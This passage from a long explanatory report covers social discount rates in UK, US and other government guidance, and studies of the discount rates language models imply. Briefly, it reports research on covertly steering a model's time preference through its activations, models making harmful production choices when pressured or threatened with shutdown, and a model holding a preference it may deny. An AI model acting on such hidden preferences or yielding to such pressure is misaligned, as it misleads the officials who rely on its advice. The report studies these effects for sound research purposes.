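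The University of York and York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* both report two of the changes, the 3% headline rate and a review of the rate every five years. Neither announcement settles whether analysts must still run the δ = 0 test, list undiscounted benefits or analyse effects beyond 125 years separately. To find out, officials have to consult the revised guidance and the formal response listed in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

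An adviser, human or AI, can pick up the wrong figure in several ways. The Treasury published editions of the Green Book in both February and October 2026, so "the 2026 Green Book" could mean a rate of 3.5% or 3%. Two decades of business cases, textbooks and academic papers also use 3.5%. Advisers can also confuse rates that include inflation with rates that exclude it. In the York Health Economics Consortium's discussion, one of its directors contrasts the Treasury's 3% with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%. The 3% excludes inflation and the 5% evidently includes it, so the gap is much smaller than it looks.

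### The United States

US agencies have had three sets of instructions since 2003, and the latest reinstates the first. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office told agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of major regulations at both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax, and is meant for rules whose costs reduce investment. The 3% rate is the inflation-adjusted yield on long-term government bonds in the decades before 2003, and is meant for rules that mainly reduce what people consume.

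Using both rates often produces two answers. Suppose a regulation costs $1 billion now and brings benefits of $75 million a year for 30 years:

| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.68 billion | +$680 million |
| 3% | $1.47 billion | +$470 million |
| 7% | $0.93 billion | −$70 million |

The regulation passes at 3% and fails at 7%, and an agency that has to report both figures must defend its choice between them. For rules that affect later generations, the 2003 text lets agencies add a test at a lower but positive rate.

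The pressure to lower these rates began before the Biden administration. In January 2017, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that bond yields had fallen far enough that the lower rate should be at most 2%. When the budget office rewrote the circular in 2023, it repeated its earlier method with newer data. Its draft set the rate at 1.7%, the average yearly return on ten-year government bonds above inflation over the previous 30 years. The final version, published in November 2023, used a measure of inflation that usually runs slightly lower, which raised the rate to 2%. It also included a schedule in which the rate falls gradually from about 2080.

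The office stopped requiring the 7% rate. Returns on private investment include a reward for bearing risk, among other things that have little to do with the value of a later benefit. Where a regulation does displace investment, the office wanted analysts to increase the cost and leave the discount rate alone. For example, if each lost dollar of investment would have supported $1.20 of consumption, analysts would count it as $1.20. Discounting at 7% instead is a much cruder correction because it shrinks benefits more the later they arrive. It removes almost 99.9% of the value of a benefit 100 years away, whatever share of the cost fell on investment.

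Critics, including some of the economists who peer-reviewed the draft, thought the office had gone too far. One objection was that an average of past yields depends on the period it covers, and yields in the 2010s were unusually low. Freeman and Groom's findings for the UK partly support this objection. They attribute the gap that opened between bond yields and the official rate to causes such as quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds and so pushes their yields down. But UK yields have since recovered to about 2% after inflation, so a rate of 2% does not depend on those years.

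A stronger objection is that government bonds are nearly risk-free, whereas the benefits of most regulations are not. Freeman and Groom start from the same 2% as the budget office and add 1 percentage point for this reason. The office answered that analysts should allow for risk when they estimate the benefits. That is correct in principle, but it is more work for analysts than using a higher rate, and an agency that skips the step will overstate the case for its rule.

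Opponents of stricter regulation also noticed that the change favoured regulation. Most regulations cost money early and bring benefits later, so more of them pass a cost-benefit test at a lower rate. A lower rate also makes repeals harder to justify, because companies save money at once and the lost benefits come later. In the example above, repealing the regulation before anyone complied would look worthwhile at 7% and harmful at 3% or 2%.

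President Trump restored the 2003 text of Circular A-4 through Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which he signed on 31 January 2025. The order, which also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one, is about compliance costs and contains no argument about discounting. The return to 3% and 7% was therefore not based on a new estimate, and bond yields no longer support the 3% rate under the method that first produced it. Because the older edition is back in force, an AI adviser that assumes the most recent edition is valid would apply the wrong rate to US federal regulations.

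### Other countries

Other governments' rates vary widely, partly because they treat risk differently. France's guidance since 2021 has used a risk-free rate of 1.2% and a risk premium of 2%, multiplied by a figure called beta, which measures how closely a project's benefits follow the economy:

r = 1.2% + β × 2%

An average project, with a beta of 1, has a rate of 3.2%, close to the UK's 3%. A project whose benefits do not depend on the state of the economy has a rate of 1.2%. In 2020, the Netherlands set a standard rate of 2.25%, the sum of a risk-free rate of −1% and a risk premium of 3.25%. Governments with similar official rates can therefore discount safe benefits at very different rates.

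Many of the experts whom Freeman and Groom consulted wanted the UK to adjust discount rates for each project's risk, as France does. Freeman and Groom recommended this only where there is good evidence, because UK data on the betas of public projects are poor. They also found that officials in countries with schedules of risk-adjusted rates use them inconsistently, even in departments that would get a lower rate.

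Since October 2024, New Zealand's Treasury has set different discount rates for projects with different purposes. The rate is 8% for commercial proposals. For proposals whose main aim is to benefit the public, it is 2% for the first 30 years, 1.5% until year 100 and 1% after that. The table compares the present value of £1 million in year 100 under different official rules.

| Rule | Present value |
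|---|---|
| New Zealand, public benefit | £195,000 |
| United States, 2023 text, at a flat 2% | £138,000 |
| UK, schedule proposed in 2026 | £78,000 |
| United States, 2003 text, at 3% | £52,000 |
| UK, schedule before October 2026 | £51,000 |
| France, average project | £43,000 |
| United States, 2003 text, at 7% | £1,150 |
| New Zealand, commercial | £450 |

In New Zealand, classifying a project as commercial rather than non-commercial divides the present value of its benefits a century from now by more than 400. This choice is made before any calculation begins, and it affects the result far more than the half-percentage-point difference in discount rates debated in Britain.

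Germany's environment agency takes the opposite approach to sensitivity tests from Freeman and Groom. It publishes two estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, using different rates of pure time preference (δ). For emissions in 2024, the estimate was €300 with δ at 1% and €880 with δ at zero. An official who sees both can tell that the 1% rate cuts the estimated harm by about two thirds.

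## What discount rates do language models apply when tested?

Official guidance specifies a discount rate for an AI adviser to use, but many questions about the future have no prescribed rate. Researchers use a test that economists designed for people to find out how models weigh the future by default. They offer a model a choice between some money now and more money later, then vary the sums and the delay. The implied discount rate is the yearly percentage that best fits the model's choices.

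Suppose a model takes $100 now over $104 in a year, but waits for $106. It switches at about $105, so its implied rate is about 5%. In general, if the model switches when the later sum reaches X and the delay is T years,

r = (X / 100)^(1/T) − 1

A model that applied a 5% annual rate to every delay would switch from taking $100 now to waiting when the later payment reached about $100.41 for a one-month wait and about $128 for a five-year wait.

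Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore ask each question many times and measure how often the model chooses to wait. They also reverse the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever is listed first.

### Models from 2023 and 2024

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, examined whether language models could stand in for people in market research. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants. Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number 1 to 36 months later. The extra tokens amounted to annual interest of 5% to 200%.

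GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest for waiting rose from 5% to 200%. No discount rate can describe these choices, because any rate implies choosing the later reward once the interest is high enough. GPT-4 responded to the interest but required far more of it than people do. With rewards in US dollars, its implied discount rate was about 119% a year, which makes $100 in a year worth about $46 now. Comparable studies of people had found rates of 4% to 30%.

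The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Across 22 languages, GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. When it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it chose to wait 34.5% of the time overall, up from 16%, and its implied discount rates fell from roughly 170–220% to 120–150%.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used much longer delays. They gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. Before fitting a rate, they checked that a model preferred some money to none and did not value a reward more because it arrived later. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro passed. Four of the others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, sometimes chose nothing now over a positive sum later.

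All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design. The fitted curve explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's answers but only 57% in Gemini Pro's, so a single rate describes Gemini Pro poorly.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Ross and colleagues did not fit a constant yearly rate. They used the hyperbolic formula that psychologists often apply to people, in which a sum x after a delay d is worth

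x / (1 + kd)

A larger k means steeper discounting. The table compares this formula, with k at 0.1 a year, with a constant rate of 10%.

| Delay | Weight at a constant 10% | Hyperbolic weight | Constant rate that would give the hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 10 years | 0.39 | 0.50 | 7.2% |
| 100 years | 0.00007 | 0.09 | 2.4% |

The falling rate in the last column resembles the declining discount rate that Weitzman derived from uncertainty. However, a person who discounts hyperbolically can change her mind just because time passes. With k at 0.1, she prefers £100 now to £150 in ten years, because the later payment is worth only £75 to her. If both payments are 20 years further away, she prefers the £150, because it is worth £37.50 to her and the £100 is worth £33.33. After 20 years, she prefers the £100 again.

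Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices fit a hyperbolic curve or an exponential one, which has a constant discount rate. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and half to 30 times as much after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted badly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

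Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but their data provide little support for this over long periods. The longest delay they tested was five years, while exponential and hyperbolic discount curves differ most over decades and centuries. They also excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

### The EconEvals patience test

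Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *EconEvals*, testing 16 models that four companies released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and repeated every question 20 times.

The researchers calculated a reliability score alongside the implied rate. The score measures how closely the model's choices match those of someone who always applies the best-fitting rate. A score of 1 means that the model always takes the money now when the later sum is below a certain amount and always waits when it is above. A model that answered erratically would score lower, and its implied rate would describe its choices less accurately.

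| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability | Rate for a 1-month delay | Rate for a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 9.0% |
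| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 12.6% |

The median discount rate across all 16 models was 5.7%. Newer models tended to be more reliable, and every model except Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 for reliability. The discount rates are a small fraction of those that Goli and Singh found for GPT-4 in 2023, but the prompts differ too much to attribute the whole change to better models.

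Two further checks support the results. In one, Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate, from 1% to 20%, the user wanted them to apply. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, even though the questions were close to the switching point, so bad arithmetic does not explain their default rates. In the other, they gave the user one of 36 names in the prompt. The names had no significant effect on the rates, and differences between models explained about 98% of the variation. This shows that a trivial change of wording does not matter, but it does not rule out an effect from a substantial one.

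Discount rates can differ sharply between a company's older and newer models. Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while Anthropic's fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Because these changes went in opposite directions, they are little help in guessing the rates of models released since this test.

The results for different delays also help test the claim that models discount hyperbolically. If GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, its 12.7% rate for one month would imply a rate of about 10% for five years. Instead, its rate fell to 6.4% at six months and then stayed close to 6%. A constant rate of about 6% plus a fixed charge of about 50 cents for waiting fits the four figures better. On $100, that charge adds 6 percentage points to the yearly rate for a one-month delay but only 0.1 points for a five-year delay.

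Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the high one-month rates. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, although waiting would have earned the equivalent of about 80% a year. It explained that $5 would not make up for the wait and the effort of tracking the payment. GPT-5's rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.4% at every delay, which is close to exponential discounting.

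### Inconsistent answers from smaller models

Reliable answers are less common among the small models that anyone can download and run. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families on sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the probability of waiting depended on the length of the delay and the size of the extra payment. A longer delay should require a larger extra payment, but the estimates for most of the models did not fit this pattern. Qwen3-4B required a smaller extra payment for longer delays, while the larger Qwen3-8B followed the expected pattern most clearly.

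Many of the questions offered enormous returns for waiting, such as a choice between $20 now and $25 in two weeks. Anyone with an annual discount rate of 5% would wait in nearly every case. The test can therefore identify models that ignore time or money, but it can't distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 7%.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a standard 27-question test written for people and found that the models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people do. This seems to contradict the studies from 2023 and 2024. The human discount rate, k, is about 0.013 per day. Extended to a full year, this means that a person would want about $575 in a year to give up $100 now. The models' rates imply roughly $160 to $260.

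The small models had implied rates of roughly 60% to 160% over a year and were still judged more patient than people, while GPT-4 was judged less patient at 119%. These judgments differ mostly because human studies produce very different rates depending on the sums and delays. Calling a model more or less patient than people therefore means little without identifying the human study used for comparison.

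Asking the models to reason step by step made the 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and the 8-billion-parameter model more patient. In GPT-4, the same request had reduced the implied discount rate.

Another of their experiments is closer to policy work, because it tested whether models respect a time horizon. The prompts offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B picked the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on its position in the list. Of 30 models, only Anthropic's Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons. A model that fails this test could, when used for policy appraisal, count benefits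 that arrive after the appraisal period ends.

### Changing a model's time preference

The simplest way to change a model's choices is to change the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure, the manipulability of time orientation, to capture how far a model's time preference moves between a prompt that emphasises the future and one that emphasises the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that work through a problem before answering, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. Both models adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were helping.

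Some manipulability is useful, since an adviser should apply the rate its user specifies. But manipulability also means an official who describes a project as an investment in the country's future may get a more favourable answer than one who describes the same project neutrally.

Researchers can also change the choice without touching the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used these to adjust Qwen3-4B in three steps:

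1. They gave the model pairs of options, one short-term and one long-term, and recorded its activations.
2. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the activations. At the best layer it was right 99% of the time. The classifier defines a direction in the activations that runs from short-term to long-term.
3. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique known as steering.

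Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, which would raise an evenly divided model's probability of choosing it from 50% to about 77%. Steering the other way favoured the short-term option. Steering also shifted answers to open-ended questions between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategically. At slightly higher strength, text quality fell.

The effect may not be specific to time, because the researchers could also tell from the same layers how reliable a chain of reasoning was. They describe the steering results as suggestive, and the experiment covers one small model. Still, it shows that whoever controls a model's internals could change how it weighs the future without any trace in the prompt. Someone who uses a commercial model through a website cannot do this or see whether anyone else has.

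### What an answer of 5% means

If a policy adviser applied the rates from EconEvals to a benefit of £1 million, the results would be as follows:

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Present value if the benefit arrives in 5 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | £830,000 | £24,000 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | £787,000 | £8,400 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | £772,000 | £5,700 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | £585,000 | £22 |

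At a 5% discount rate, a £1 million benefit 100 years from now is worth about £7,600 today, or 0.76% of its original value. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed for the UK, it is worth about ten times as much. Any rate above about 4.7% leaves less than 1% of a benefit's value after a century, and 13 of the 16 models had higher rates. The rates for GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Opus would give values within about 7% of each other for a benefit five years away, but for a benefit a century away, GPT-5 mini's figure would be more than four times as high.

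It would be a mistake to read these rates as the models' views about people in 2126. Fish and colleagues tested delays of up to five years and leave open whether the rates apply in other situations. They see the scores mainly as a way to rank models. Ross and colleagues' longest delay was 50 years, but it concerned a payment to a single recipient.

A model's answers may also just reflect interest rates. Someone who can earn 5% on her savings should take $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient she is. Most of the implied rates in EconEvals are between 4% and 7%, close to the yield of around 5% on five-year UK government bonds in 2026. Models that have learned standard personal finance advice would be expected to give similar rates.

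Goli and Singh sorted the reasons GPT-4 gave for its choices by topic and found three main themes: the risk that the later reward might not arrive, what the money could earn in the meantime, and urgent needs. GPT-4 mentioned risk more often as the delay grew. All three are good reasons for one person to take money early, but none is pure time preference (δ).

The standard question also leaves out inflation. If a model's 5% allows for inflation of 2%, the rate after inflation is only about 2.9%, and a benefit in 100 years keeps 5.5% of its value instead of 0.76%. Even a rate of 5% after inflation would not show that the model favors earlier generations, since the Ramsey rule can give 5% with δ at zero. A researcher would have to know what growth and μ the model assumed to estimate δ from its choices, and the money tests measure neither.

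Models may also choose differently when they advise someone else. In a separate experiment on gambling, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 reacted differently to possible losses when it played an elderly person than when it advised one. They did not repeat this for time discounting, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model would treat a government's choices like its own. EconEvals is closer to advice because the model chooses for a user, but the same user receives the money whichever option the model picks, whereas in climate policy one generation pays and another benefits.

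All the implied rates above come from choices about money. A direct test would ask about lives and hold everything else constant, for example by offering to save 100 people now or 110 equally well-off people in 2126 with equal certainty. Mazeika and colleagues did ask models to compare lives, but in different countries, not at different dates. They inferred that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference the model may deny when asked directly. The same method would work for comparing lives in different years.

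## How does training shape AI advice on long-term policy?

The money-choice experiments show what models pick, but they don't explain where those choices come from. An AI adviser's view of the future could enter by four routes: the text its developer used in pretraining, later training that rewards the answers people like, the principles the developer has published, and the documents an official supplies with a question. These can pull in different directions. Suppose that in December 2026 an official asks a model whether a flood barrier in England is worth its cost, and does not mention a discount rate:

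| Route | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model applies 3.5%, the UK rate in almost everything written before October 2026 |
| Training on preferred answers | The model offers a conventional rate with caveats, and leans towards whatever the official seems to think |
| Developer's principles | The model follows accepted professional practice, and draws attention to serious or irreversible harm |
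| Documents supplied | The model applies 3% if the official attaches the current Green Book, and 3.5% if she attaches an old business case |

Researchers do not appear to have tested these predictions directly. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which had four models divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, describes quantitative tests of this kind as scarce. Most of the evidence comes from related questions, such as how models rate climate policies or choose between charities.

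### Text from pretraining

For more than twenty years, writers have given the Green Book's standard discount rate as 3.5%. A model trained to predict this text will offer 3.5% unless something corrects it. The American record is less consistent because it includes rates of 2%, 3% and 7% from different editions of the same circular.

Pretraining text also contains Ramsey's argument against discounting welfare, both sides of the Stern dispute and much longtermist writing. A model trained on it should therefore give a firm answer about which rate the Treasury uses and a much less predictable one about whether δ ought to be zero. It could summarise the ethical argument accurately and still use 3.5% in a spreadsheet.

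There is experimental evidence that changing a model's training text can change its decisions about lasting harm. For *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) wrote documents, based on real scientific papers, that describe how people and ecosystems depend on each other and what people lose when they destroy something they cannot restore. Economists call the second idea option value. For example, keeping a forest preserves the choice of what to do with it while nobody knows what it will turn out to be worth. Northen and Wang then further pretrained five openly available models on these documents.

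They then asked each model to divide a production quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, in five scenarios and at six levels of pressure. The levels ran from a neutral request, through a threat to shut the model down, to an instruction to ignore side effects. Each model made ten attempts at each combination, for a total of 300 decisions. After the extra training, harmful decisions fell from 70 to 0 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from 105 to 3 for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 109 to 85 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had the smallest proportional improvement.

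All 70 of Llama's harmful decisions came at the two highest levels of pressure. It protected the ecosystem every time until someone told it to ignore side effects. People who commission policy advice seldom threaten the adviser, but they often say which effects to leave out.

Northen and Wang also tested a control set of documents, similar in style and length but with no living things in them. Training a smaller model on these documents brought no improvement, so the ecological content seems to have mattered. But they trained each model only once, and results varied with the test. When Llama had to pick from a fixed list of options, it still made the harmful choice in about 64% of the irreversible scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure. The experiment concerned damage to ecosystems and did not measure how much weight the models give to people in later centuries.

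Training text can give a model a preference that the text never states. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6, or briefly training it further on a small set of examples. The examples were short stories, written for the study, in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets. The narration hints, through posture and gesture, that the helper enjoys or dislikes the work. Offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, the original model chose the spreadsheet 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories about helpers who enjoyed spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them.

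If a hint in a character's body language can do this, a model might also learn from thousands of business cases that apply a 3.5% discount rate without justification that 3.5% is the normal rate. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the stories were the whole of a small, concentrated training set, while impact assessments are a tiny part of pretraining text.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closest to measuring a model's longtermism. In each of its 6,000 stories, one character argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today, while the other asks questions. The narration mentions an object, such as a sweatshirt, that links the character making the argument to an elite university or a less prestigious one. The researchers varied which position was paired with which kind of university, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each version, and tested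 the resulting models with 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 choices between fictional charities.

| Stories used in training | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite speakers favour future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite speakers favour people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

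As released, GPT-4.1 leaned towards people alive today. The stories easily shifted its views, and shifted them more towards those of speakers from elite universities. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to picture an AI assistant as similar to such people. Their method was artificial, but the result is at least a reason to ask whose arguments about future generations a training set contains, as well as how many.

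The second row makes it hard to summarize a model's attitude to the future in a single figure. Training on stories that made both cases, with universities assigned at random, hardly changed the open answers but raised the charity figure from 16% to 69%. Someone who had run only the charity test would have concluded that the model had become a longtermist. Similar shifts followed training on neutral stories in other experiments.

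### Rewards for balanced answers

In the training that follows pretraining, someone comparing two replies about a carbon tax may well prefer the one that mentions several considerations and recommends something familiar. If so, the training would push models towards the middle of the range of opinion they learned, which for discounting is a rate between about 2% and 4%. It would also encourage flattery. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human judges tended to prefer answers that agreed with them.

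An early comparison with experts fits the first prediction. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave ChatGPT a survey that almost 800 climate policy researchers had already answered. ChatGPT gave effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility the highest score for importance in judging a climate policy. It rated six policy instruments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving three a 4, two a 3 and information campaigns a 2. It did not strongly disagree with any of ten statements about carbon pricing.

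Salekpay and colleagues thought most of the answers were informative and less biased than those of experts from particular disciplines. But they saw a weakness in this balance, because the chatbot seemed to give all the available information equal weight, whether or not it was relevant. An adviser that did this would report both Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates without helping an official choose between them.

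Little in the survey depended on how ChatGPT values the future. The survey defined efficiency as reaching a given emissions target at the lowest cost, which can be judged without valuing the damage avoided after 2100, and equity as avoiding policies that fall hardest on the poor. When the researchers asked an open question about gaps in knowledge on carbon pricing, ChatGPT listed ten, starting with the best carbon price. It did not list discounting, although discounting largely determines that price.

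A study by Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia bears more directly on long-term advice. The researchers asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures. They emphasised what governments should do and gave less attention to businesses, investors and social justice. Van der Ven warns in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that people who use such text uncritically may come to support ineffective responses to ecological crises.

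In climate economics, gradual action and a high discount rate go together because Nordhaus's case for modest early cuts depended on his rate. The chatbots may have favored gradual action without any such reasoning. Most environmental policy that governments have adopted is incremental, so most text about it describes incremental measures, and a cautious answer is less likely to annoy raters. The study also covered old models. According to TUN's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions*, two of the four were GPT-4 and Claude 2, which both date from 2023.

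Models may also be weak at the parts of policy appraisal that would reveal long-term risks. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compares GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's recommendations on Chinese social security with those of human researchers. The human researchers did better at controlling costs, anticipating resistance and managing risk. The comparison covers only ten papers, so it is weak evidence about other policies.

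### Green opinions and ordinary prices

Kunkel and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the picture of cautious chatbots. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven questions concern feelings, including whether it is worrying to think about the environment people are leaving to future generations, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Each group of questions was scored from 0 to 10, and 19 of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both, while only four scored lower on both. Most of the differences were modest, with 22 models falling within the normal spread of German opinion.

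The same models gave fairly ordinary estimates of the cost of pollution. When the researchers asked what emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, most models answered between €50 and €200, below the lower of the German environment agency's two estimates, €300. Eleven of the models answered €100 or less, close to the 2025 average price of about €73 for a permit in the EU's carbon market.

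These low figures for carbon may have simpler explanations than pure time preference, although heavy discounting would also produce them. Text about carbon is full of market prices and older, lower estimates of damage, and a model may reproduce them without doing any calculation. Kunkel and colleagues are cautious about all their questions on money. Some models' valuations of ecosystems changed by orders of magnitude when the question asked for billions instead of trillions.

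The carbon prices that models suggested correlated only weakly with the attitudes they expressed toward future generations. A model can express strong concern for future generations and then suggest a carbon price that takes little account of them. The price matters more to a policy adviser because it is used in the calculations.

The choice of model also matters. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) asked five models, 100 times each, to act as an organisation's decision-maker and split a budget of one million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising. On average, all five gave the green project the larger share, but the amount ranged from 541,000 for DeepSeek to 727,500 for Llama, a gap of almost a fifth of the budget. The task involved no delay, so it did not measure discount rates.

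Nearly all these tests required models to answer with a number or a multiple-choice option. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values models express in short and longer answers. The answers were less consistent on contentious public issues than on everyday moral dilemmas. An official who asks for a ten-page appraisal may therefore get advice that weighs the future differently from the model's questionnaire answers.

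### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models and directly shapes their behaviour. Anthropic's live version still had that passage on 29 November 2026.

Parts of Claude's constitution bear on long-term harm. It says humanity should avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to powerful AI, a concern that would apply even more strongly to extinction. It also says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing and not just immediate interests, but this covers only one living person's future. The constitution separates the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should take into account. People born in 2126 can't give instructions,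 so they could only be in the second group.

None of this sets a weight for welfare in 2126. Claude's constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, which suggests that Claude's answers about δ would depend on the context. Under the constitution, Claude should also voice disagreement but respect users' reasonable decisions within their own purview. This suggests that Claude would use a policy team's official rate and might comment on it. A department that buys a specialised model should not assume it will behave this way, because the constitution is for Anthropic's general-access models.

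OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

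These values could conflict in a long-term appraisal. Flooding in 2126 is a foreseeable consequence of building on low ground, and it will affect the people living there. But the professional norm for government economists in Britain is to follow the Green Book, and a model that does so will reduce the value of the flood damage by more than nine tenths before adding it to the total. Faithfulness to intent also supports using the Green Book, since an official who asks for a business case presumably wants one that the Treasury will accept. A model could satisfy all five values by using the standard rate and explaining how much the result depends on it.

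OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec probably changed little here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The superseded version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included the aim of preventing serious harm to users or others.

Published principles are better evidence of what a company intends than of what its models do. Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI made a similar admission about its own models in 2025. Testing whether the principles affect advice about the future would require comparing versions of one model trained with and without them, which only a developer can easily do.

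### Documents and instructions

Officials have the most control over the material they supply. Good models nearly always apply a discount rate they are given, as the EconEvals test showed. An official who attaches the current Green Book should therefore get an analysis that uses 3%, whatever the model learned in pretraining. Much less is known about what happens when the attached documents conflict, for example when they include the new guidance and five older business cases that use 3.5%.

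Naming a professional role in the prompt can also shift a model's answers. Kunkel and colleagues repeated their survey on three models, either assigning the model a role, with instructions such as "You are a CFO", or having the user claim the role. They measured how far the model's two attitude scores moved from their starting point, using the straight-line distance on the 0-to-10 scales. For six professional roles, the average shift was between 1.3 and 2.0 points when the role was assigned to the model. When the user claimed the role, the shift was 0.7 for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

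Those shifts are large, since all 31 models' original scores were roughly between 6 and 10. Playing an employee of an environmental charity raised both scores in all three models, and playing an economic liberal tended to lower them. A chatbot with its user's workplace stored in memory could therefore give an environment ministry and a finance ministry different impressions of the same policy, even if neither asked for a tailored answer.

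An official might try to correct a model's bias towards the present by telling it to consider the long term. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such an instruction in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They invented 100 American voters and had four models vote on policies for them. Each model voted both as a delegate, predicting how the voter would vote, and as a trustee, estimating what would be best for the voter.

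One version of the trustee method is ordinary discounting:

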